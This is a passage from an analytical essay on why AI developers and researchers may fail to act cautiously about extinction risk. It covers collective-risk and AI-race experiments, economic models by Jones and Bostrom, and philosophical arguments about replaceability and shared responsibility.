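2. An expensive chip costs €1, so the player who gives it is €0.80 worse off. Yet the ten members together gain €2 from it.
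3. Selfish players therefore keep their expensive chips. That leaves at most 100 cheap ones, and 100 chips give no protection at all.
4. Once the cheap chips can't prevent the loss, each returns only €0.05 to a player who paid €0.10 for it. So selfish players keep those as well.

Everyone then loses €15 and ends up €14 worse off than if all ten players had given all their chips. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns the most by holding back, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone cooperated. Real players were less selfish than this. Many gave exactly their ten cheap chips, and the average group gave 77 in total, which was too few to prevent the loss.

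AI looks more like the version with the uncertain threshold. Many researchers fear that people could no longer control an AI system above some level of capability, but nobody knows where that level is or whether the next training run will cross it. A company that spends three more months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay and gets only a small share of the reduction in risk, like a player giving an expensive chip. Unlike the chips, which add up, the danger from AI may depend mostly on the least careful developer, in which case one company's caution achieves even less. The players also knew that a threshold existed, while some AI researchers doubt that AI has one.

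The pledges also give reason to be cautious about voluntary promises. When the threshold was uncertain, the average group pledged about 158 chips and gave half of that. In the follow-up questionnaire, players described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. An AI company could make an ambitious safety promise for the same reason, without intending to deceive, and then do less when it has to follow through.

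Better knowledge of the threshold would help if it were precise enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line, with cooperation usually succeeding when the uncertainty was small and collapsing when it was large. The payoffs in their first game suggest that the line falls at a range of roughly 16 chips, instead of 100, because an expensive chip is worth its €1 to the giver only if the range is that narrow. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty about climate thresholds would have to fall to almost nothing, which he considered impossible.

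Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models can be seen as an attempt to narrow the range. Companies could also agree on a red line, but crossing it wouldn't itself cause the loss, so a company that thinks the line too cautious has a reason to cross it unless somebody imposes a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country as long as others joined.

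According to a review of these experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups with an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, so even vague warnings can be useful.

### Binding votes and spokespeople for the future

Most people in such games are willing to cooperate, but a minority can still ruin the outcome. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each player may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another follows. The current players gain nothing from restraint, so the game is a purer test of concern for future generations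 than Jacquet's experiment with oaks.

When players decided individually, 68% took a fair share of ten units or less, but only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and by the fourth generation none was left. The researchers then had each generation vote on how much to take and gave every player the median of the five votes. With voting, all 20 pools survived every generation.

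We can roughly estimate how much of this the vote itself explains. If one greedy player is enough to empty a pool, all five must show restraint, and with 68% of players doing so the chance is about 15%. A median vote needs only three restrained players, which raises the chance to about 81%. Voting also made players want to take less. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, probably because players no longer feared that others would take what they had left. At that share, the chance of a restrained majority is nearly 99%.

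The vote has to bind everyone to work. In another version, a vote among three players bound only those three, and the other two could take as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 generations and found that 84% of pools survived when the vote bound all five players and 1.5% survived when it bound three. A safety rule that covers three of the five leading AI companies could fail in the same way, particularly if the other two can build a dangerous system by themselves.

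It also matters who votes, because a median vote protects later generations only if most voters already want to protect them. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey were evenly split between a slower and a faster pace, so the median researcher would probably vote for something close to the present pace. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

Another remedy leaves the decision with the same people but asks one of them to speak for future generations. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016), groups of three discussed a choice between an option that paid them more but left less for later groups and a sustainable option that paid them less but left later groups no worse off. Some groups included a member who had to speak for future generations. Of the participants who negotiated with such a person, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28%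 of those who negotiated without one.

The effect is large for such a simple intervention, though part of it may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. A spokesperson also faces less opposing pressure in a laboratory, because none of the three people had investors and the spokesperson could not lose a job for performing the role well.

### A race between two players

Very few experiments have put human players in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each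 round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In the 90% version, a race has an expected length of nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe in a race of that length, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7. A single Unsafe choice therefore greatly raises a player's expected score as long as the rival doesn't do the same, but repeated Unsafe choices by both players leave them with almost nothing.

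Participants chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction. The rival's previous move did predict Unsafe choices. In one of the paper's models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. A mathematical model of competing firms in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that rivals can also slow down when one company credibly commits to caution.

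The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker, because its statistical significance depends on which other variables the model includes.

The game also makes safety more attractive than a real AI race does. A player who always chose Safe could never suffer a setback, however reckless the rival was, but a careful AI company's staff would die along with everyone else if a competitor's system caused extinction. Caution therefore protects a company less than it protected the participants, who still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

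In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. They reported that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Role-play allows for bargaining and bluffing, which a choice between two buttons does not. But the evidence consists of the facilitators' observations, and there was no comparison group.

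### How far the results apply to AI companies

The most obvious difference between these games and AI development is the stakes. Players risked at most a few dozen euros, while an executive who slows down might lose a company, and everyone might die if nobody slows down. Since both possible losses are so much larger than in the games, it is hard to say whether developers would be more selfish or more generous than the players were.

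Repetition probably helps AI companies in some respects. They watch one another through many model releases and can match a competitor's caution, though the race game suggests that they may also match its recklessness. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had five practice rounds before they played for money, whereas AI companies can learn from smaller accidents but would have no chance to learn from extinction.

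The games may understate how much AI developers would cooperate, because the players were anonymous. Jacquet's players could not punish or reward one another and had no reputations to protect, and she expects they would have cooperated more otherwise. Leaders of AI companies know each other, and their employees and the press can shame them by name. On the other hand, players in the race game saw every Unsafe choice their rival made, while an AI company can't easily see how much testing a competitor has skipped.

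The games had two to ten players at a time, roughly the number of leading AI companies but far fewer than their thousands of employees, each of whom has much less influence than one player in ten. Even among companies, having few players doesn't guarantee success if a single holdout can cause the disaster. In a collective-risk experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players persevere when the group was falling behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

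Players also gave up money that the experimenters had just given them and that they had never counted on, whereas an AI researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous project may be giving up a salary that already pays a mortgage.

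## What caution costs one person

A person can sincerely want humanity to survive and still take a job that endangers it, because they get the rewards while others bear nearly all of the danger. Katja Grace makes this argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), in response to the assumption that almost nobody would deploy an AI system they knew to be dangerous. She argues that people may well deploy one if they benefit from it, if extinction is only a risk, not a certainty, and if they don't value humanity's survival radically more than everything else in their lives. She thinks this is common, and points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. Anyone who expects others to take the same risk anyway has even less reason to hold back.

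One of Grace's examples is a project leader who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet. The leader believes that models become an existential threat at some scale but doesn't know which, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the leader's career. The leader values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times as much as that career.

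Suppose we count the leader's career as 1 and humanity's future as 10, the most that the example allows. Cancelling removes a 1% chance of losing humanity's future, which is worth 0.1, and a 1% chance that the leader's career ends with everyone else's, which is worth 0.01. So cancelling makes sense only if the leader would lose less than 11% of the career's value, and Grace supposes that the loss would be much larger. If the risk were 10%, cancelling would make sense even if the leader lost the entire career.

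A leader who values humanity ten times as much as their career, and their career about as much as staying alive, gives each stranger one 800-millionth of the weight they give themselves. Few people would endorse that weight, but most wouldn't notice that their decision implied it, because concern grows so slowly as the number of lives at stake rises.

The leader, or a successor, will face the same choice again with the next model. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of being the dangerous one, the cumulative chance of disaster passes 50% at the sixty-ninth model, even though nobody accepted more than a 1% risk on any one model.

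Part of Grace's argument is out of date. She expected that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decision, so the leader would have time to enjoy the career. Developers who fear extinction within ten years, as Evan Hubinger does, can't count on having that time.

### The price of refusing

The refusal of the researcher in the earlier example would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, while a hypothetical executive could lower it by one percentage point. Both value their own lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use.

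| Who refuses | Fall in extinction risk | Worth to that person | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | 8,000 |
| Executive | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 80 million |

The executive has ten thousand times as much influence but still receives only one eight-billionth of the benefit. Counting twenty relatives and friends whose lives matter as much to the executive as their own raises the private value to $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the value of 80 million lives.

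AI companies pay enough to outweigh these private benefits. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The executive's $100,000 is less than one month's share of that. Earlier in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description. Well-paid people usually spend more on their own safety, so a value of $10 million per life may be too low for them, but even at $100 million the researcher's refusal is worth only $100 to the researcher.

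A little concern for strangers is enough to justify caution for the executive, as it was for the researcher, though self-interest alone is not enough for either. By the same formula, the executive should give up even $1 billion if a stranger's life counts for more than 1/800,000 as much as their own. The threshold at which the researcher should give up $1 million is ten times higher. The moral case for caution is therefore much stronger for executives than for their staff.

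Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, though nobody seems to have published how much they were worth. A week earlier, he had arranged to move from training models to researching how to make them safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He could probably have spent two months on that work and left with his first shares. He said the financial cost barely affected his decision.

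Jacob Coxon's OpenAI shares made the loss of his unvested Anthropic equity easier to bear. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier researchers who quit over safety, typically after years in the job and once their shares had vested. High pay may therefore keep people in their jobs until the next vesting date, then later give them enough money to leave.

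In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the engineer Antonin (2026) tells those who stay for the salary to say so instead of making excuses. He cites a survey in which 53% of tech workers would discourage a newcomer from entering their field. But the survey covered tech workers in general, and the complaints he takes from it are about exhaustion and poor quality, so it is weak evidence about why researchers who fear extinction stay.

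### How much risk growth is worth

So far, the cautious choice has failed because one person bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) removes that problem by imagining a planner who decides for a population that shares AI's gains and danger equally. Population size then cancels out, and the planner chooses what a typical selfish person would choose.

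Jones needs a way to compare being richer with being alive. He sets the value of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life at

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ = 1. Here c is consumption, counted so that today's American average is 1, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes life worth living. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year, in line with the $10 million value of a life.

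Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He deliberately chose a high growth rate, and he says he made up the risk figure. The planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point a 1% chance of losing everything exactly offsets 10% growth.

1. If γ = 1, life becomes more valuable only slowly as people get richer. Consumption has to rise 55-fold before the planner stops. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three.
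2. If γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times average consumption, which reaches ten when c is only 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.
3. If γ = 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the planner never starts for any of the three values of γ. People who agree about the benefits can thus reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the risk, and no evidence can currently settle that disagreement.

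A second version of the model has a one-time risk of extinction at launch. If people don't launch, they keep 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the largest risk that Jones's planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

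When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because the value of a year of life can never exceed ū. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and people can weigh them directly against the years that extinction would take away.

Jones observes that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, which applies to AI developers. With γ = 2, an average American would accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. For someone who consumes ten times the average, a year of life is worth 69 times their annual consumption, and the limit falls to about 0.14%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 1% a year, well above that limit. Well-paid staff who share his estimate would have to want something other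 than a higher standard of living, or doubt that their own work changes the risk.

Several of Jones's assumptions favour accepting the risk from AI. In the first version of his model, the economy doesn't grow without AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds ordinary growth, which weakens the case for high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Derek Parfit that extinction is far worse, because it also prevents all future generations, would accept much less risk.

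In this model, caring about future generations doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk climbs above 90%, because future people would live longer too. This result depends on assuming that people who refuse AI now will never get longer lives any other way. If waiting twenty years made the same medicine available more safely, the argument for accepting a 90% risk would disappear.

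### What everyone together should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers how much Americans should pay to reduce the risk if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and during which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

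In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that even if the country places no value on future generations, it should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations.

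These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. In his March 2025 draft, Jones seems to measure spending in decades of income and the value of life in years of income, which inflates the benefit tenfold. With consistent units, spending 15.8% of GDP is the right amount for a starting risk of 10%. A starting risk of 1% justifies no spending unless the money reduces risk more effectively than he assumes.

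In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so heavy spending could still be worthwhile for a country that believes those estimates, but not for any one citizen. An American who paid the $134,000 as one of 340 million contributors would lower their own risk of death by about one in ten billion, which is worth a tenth of a cent.

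In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They base this on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to distant generations. Their argument and Jones's both depend on a decision-maker who can spend on everyone's behalf. Jones writes that AI companies' actions impose "huge externalities", meaning harms to people who have no part in the decision.

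### Forty years of life against 1,400

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped to alarm Coxon, has since made a bold case for accepting the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He argues that because they will all die anyway, AI development is more like dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than Russian roulette.

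In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom's formula gives a lower limit when the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people cared 3% less about each successive year of their future, as many economists assume, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years.

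Bostrom also works out how long to delay launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth every year, waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people die of other causes in that time, so it is best to launch at once. With the same rate of decline, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and about nine years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom's more elaborate models often favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can test the actual system.

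The 2.5% is an average over the whole population and is far too high for the young. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year. If waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, such a person avoids about ten times as much risk as they take on, and would probably do well to wait for more than a decade. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the comfortable and secure. Many AI researchers are young, healthy and rich, so his argument gives them less reason to hurry than almost anyone.

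Relying on life expectancy also gives strange results at these extremes. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die, so the same calculation would justify a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, as long as the other four lived for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to that on behalf of their families. Bostrom allows for this reluctance by counting each extra year of life as worth a little less than the one before, but the modest correction he uses lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.

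Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who at 58 might be expected to gain from an early launch, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*). In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. The paper lists many ways a pause could backfire, and Bostrom does not derive a particular policy from it.

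### Whether sharing the danger makes developers careful

Some people think developers need no further reason to be careful because they would die in the catastrophe too. Unlike a factory owner, who can live upstream of the pollution he causes, developers could not escape human extinction.

This argument works for someone who wants only money. With γ = 2 in Jones's function, a person who already consumes ten times the American average should accept no more than a 1.4% chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. At a hundred times the average, the limit is 0.14%. If rich, selfish executives controlled the whole risk and had only consumption to gain, they would be very careful.

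But people who build AI can hope for more than consumption. Jones's planner accepts much larger risks for a longer life, and Bostrom mentions glory and influence as private reasons to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A selfish person counts only the loss of their own lifetime, not the loss of all the generations that would have followed.

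Executives also have a selfish reason to avoid only the risk that their own company adds. Suppose that competitors would create a 10% risk of extinction whatever one company does, and that the company's own project would raise it to 10.5%. Cancelling the project would reduce its chief executive's risk of dying by only half a percentage point, a reduction worth $50,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The other ten points give the executive a strong interest in an agreement that binds every company, but no selfish reason to stop alone.

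## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A researcher who fears extinction may still see no point in refusing work if they are sure a colleague would take it over tomorrow. In its strongest form, the argument is that plenty of other people can and want to do the work, and would finish it at about the same time, so the danger is the same whether or not this researcher takes part. By refusing, the researcher would lose a salary and some say over how the work proceeds, and both would go to somebody who may worry less. On this reasoning, there is no reason to refuse, and a careful person even has a reason to stay.

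A complete altruist could accept every step of this argument. It depends on a factual claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused, and on a moral claim that an act matters only for the difference it makes.

### The weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would be better off without such research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover almost any crime, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

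Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't dismiss the excuse outright and looks instead for consequences the scientist has left out. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful work that the person who takes it might never have done. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas the other applicant, if turned down, would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. And a scientist who accepts the job while secretly planning to work slowly may find that the habit of deceit spreads.

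These side effects aren't always decisive. Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept the job. Few researchers at frontier AI companies are in that position. Other employers want them, and newspapers in several countries covered Jacob Coxon's resignation, though a fiftieth resignation would probably get less attention.

Glover also describes side effects that reinforce themselves, which he calls spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, one researcher's resignation could make it easier for the next to resign, and every worried researcher who quietly keeps working makes doing so look normal.

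The usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", is weaker than it seems. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a description of the act must include the relevant circumstances. If every scientist accepted a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise have taken, the amount of weapons research would stay about the same.

### Acts that do harm only together

Parfit (1984) devotes a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* to mistakes in this kind of moral arithmetic. In one of his cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten people elsewhere. That person should do so, because the other four will save the miners anyway. Parfit therefore agrees that replaceability matters, and that nobody should claim credit for a benefit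 that would have happened without them.

But Parfit denies that the effects of a person's own act are all that matter. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit says an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To exclude bystanders, he defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

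If five companies would each have built the same fatal system, the group that causes the disaster includes all five. Each shares the blame, though none could have prevented it alone. But it doesn't follow that any one of them ought to stop alone. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Parfit thinks everyone should pour, but his principle applies only where each person believes that enough others will contribute. An AI researcher who doesn't believe that enough others will resign can share the blame for the outcome without having a clear duty to resign.

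Glover has a similar case about stealing. A hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, and no villager would miss any single bean. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, explains that the bandits can't plead innocence because each goes home with a hundred beans, one villager's whole lunch.

### What one departure is worth

Someone who judges an act only by the difference it makes can also object to the excuse, by counting small chances of making a difference. In a large group, any one act is unlikely to be decisive, meaning that the collective outcome would have been different without it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes why this troubles consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They seem unable to condemn any of the acts that together produce a bad result.

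Kagan answers that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small effect. If a shop orders chickens in boxes of 25, only one purchase in 25 triggers an order for a new box, and the rest change nothing. The blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) generalizes this to a 1/N chance of causing N deaths, which comes to one expected death per purchase. Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers, who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

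Suppose that a project employs 1,000 AI researchers and stalls if at least 50 of them leave. One researcher is considering leaving and knows only that the number of others who leave is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The researcher's departure changes the outcome only if exactly 49 others leave, because with more the project stalls anyway and with fewer it continues anyway. The probability of exactly 49 others leaving is 1 in 100, so the researcher's departure raises the chance of a stall from 50% to 51%.

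This still assumes that the company can't fill the post. When someone refuses a job, the employer can raise pay to attract somebody else, but it will then hire slightly fewer people overall. In a standard model of a labour market, one refusal reduces the number of people doing the work by

d / (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the supply of willing workers grows. If d is 1 and s is 4, each refusal removes a fifth of a job. For a rare skill, s might be only 0.25, and each refusal removes four fifths of a job. The table treats these fractions as the chance that the post stays vacant, and counts only vacant posts towards the 50.

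Rival companies reduce the effect further. Suppose a permanent stall would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point if rivals stopped too, but by only 0.1 percentage points if they carried on.

| Who leaves | Chance the post stays vacant | Share of the gain that survives | Fall in extinction risk | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced researcher, rivals carry on | 20% | 10% | 2 in a million | 16,000 |
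| Rare specialist, rivals carry on | 80% | 10% | 8 in a million | 64,000 |
| Easily replaced researcher, rivals stop | 20% | 100% | 20 in a million | 160,000 |

In the table, whose inputs are all invented, replaceability reduces the effect of leaving but does not eliminate it. The easily replaced researcher would be certain to make no difference only if the company were certain to fill the post or rivals were certain to undo the whole gain. With the values used earlier, that researcher should give up $1 million if a stranger's life counts for more than about 1/160,000 as much as their own.

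### Where the calculation breaks down

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the chance of being decisive is often far smaller than Kagan's calculation implies. Shops throw some meat away and farms don't respond to every change in sales, so a single purchase may not affect production at all.

The worked example has the same weakness, because it assumes the number of other departures is spread evenly around the threshold. Suppose each of the other 999 researchers has an independent 1% chance of leaving. About ten will leave, and the chance that exactly 49 do is less than one in a billion billion. If each has a 5% chance of leaving, that chance is about 6%. The value of leaving depends heavily on how close colleagues are to leaving, which few people know.

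That ignorance partly restores the force of Kagan's reply. If a researcher thinks her colleagues all have the same probability of leaving, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10%, the chance returns to about 1 in 100. Colleagues also don't decide independently, since a frightening incident can prompt many of them to leave together. Budolfson's objection is strongest when a researcher has good evidence that hardly anyone else will leave.

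AI companies may also be making themselves less dependent on individual employees. Coxon said in an interview that he did surprisingly little programming himself, and Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that he had been handing much of his work to AI systems. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development, a figure thezvi cites. If AI can fill a vacancy, the "someone else" in the argument need not be a person, and more people would have to leave to stall a project.

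In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky disputes his claim that when many imperceptible effects add up to a noticeable harm, some single act must have made the difference. Her objection may matter less for delay, which doesn't need a single decisive act. If a thousand researchers contribute equally to a year's progress, each accounts for about nine hours of it. Someone who thinks an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point should value those nine hours at a reduction of ten in a million, before any discount for replacement and rivals.

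Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) later suggested that an act can help bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to occur because too few people act that way. By this standard, a researcher who resigns while the result is still open has helped, even if eighty others turn out to have resigned too. Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021) illustrates the conflict with a shortcut across a beautiful lawn that walkers are ruining. Each walker seems to have a reason to go round, yet the lawn will look the same if one of them doesn't.

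### Mice for money

Most people don't make this calculation, but they do seem to find a harmful act easier when others are involved. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 in return for the death of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers looked after those that participants spared. Among people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Others took part in a market where a seller, who controlled a mouse's life, bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. In this market, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% did.

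The result is weak evidence that people excuse themselves by saying someone else would do it, although economists have treated it as a warning about markets in general. A buyer could turn to another seller only in the larger market. In the two-person version, a seller who refused was certain to save the mouse, yet sellers agreed to let it die almost as often as in the larger market.

Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested the effect of feeling decisive more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people into groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. People were more likely to take the money in these groups than when each decided alone about one mouse, and their beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive explained much of the difference.

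Part of this shift is reasonable. If the other seven behave like the lone deciders in the first experiment, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or 1.3%. Refusing then saves about a tenth of a mouse in expectation, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. Kagan's large stake doesn't make up for the small chance when a single taker is enough to kill all the mice. The same would be true of AI if any one careless developer could cause the disaster, and the excuse is strongest in that case.

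Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir raised a different problem with the original study in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). Traders had repeated opportunities to give in, while people deciding alone chose only once. When Bartling and his colleagues copied that design, they found the same gap between the two groups, but it did not appear when people deciding alone also faced the choice repeatedly. The gap therefore seems to come more from repetition than from the market. AI developers also face repeated choices, with every new model.

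In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir also tested the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Participants were more willing to take a selfish option when someone else could take it instead, but only if no social norm already marked that option as immoral. There is no settled norm against training frontier models. Eminent scientists do it, while others call it reckless, so the excuse should be effective in AI development.

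### Believing what the work requires

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't simply believe whatever suits them, because they need a justification that would look reasonable to a neutral observer. "Someone else will do it" is useful as such a justification because it is often partly true and hard to check.

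Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose work on deep learning helped make today's systems possible, describes his own motivated reasoning in an open letter in the newsletter Transformer. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could continue the research he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with what he saw, and he began working on the risks.

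Researchers can justify continuing their work by assuming that they are replaceable and others would create the danger anyway or, as Bengio did, that others will remove it. Bengio's account is a recollection, and he has an interest in the matter, because the letter urges safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies and the non-profit he runs, LawZero, wants to recruit them. But a scientist gains little by admitting to bad reasoning about his life's work, and he was in a good position to notice it.

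Bengio also quotes Coxon, who told Time that his former colleagues had accepted, in an "atmosphere of almost resignation", that the race was happening. They concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, he said, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spinning out of control. By his account, they had given up on a different outcome, which people can do without thinking the danger is remote.

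Such fatalism can bring about the situation it assumes. To judge how many others might act, each researcher relies partly on watching them, and mostly sees them working. In the example above, a team whose members each have a 5% chance of leaving is close to stalling the project. If its members mistake that chance for 1%, each will conclude that leaving is pointless, and most of those who would have left may stay. They would learn more from a confidential staff poll than from watching one another work.

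Glover saw a danger in his own conclusions. According to the Pomona College notes, he considered whether only the few people who understand the idea that harmless-seeming acts are permissible should know about it, because others would use bad versions of it to justify terrible behaviour. AI researchers can understand the good version, but they can also construct a bad one, and they would benefit greatly if it were sound.

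### Better us than them

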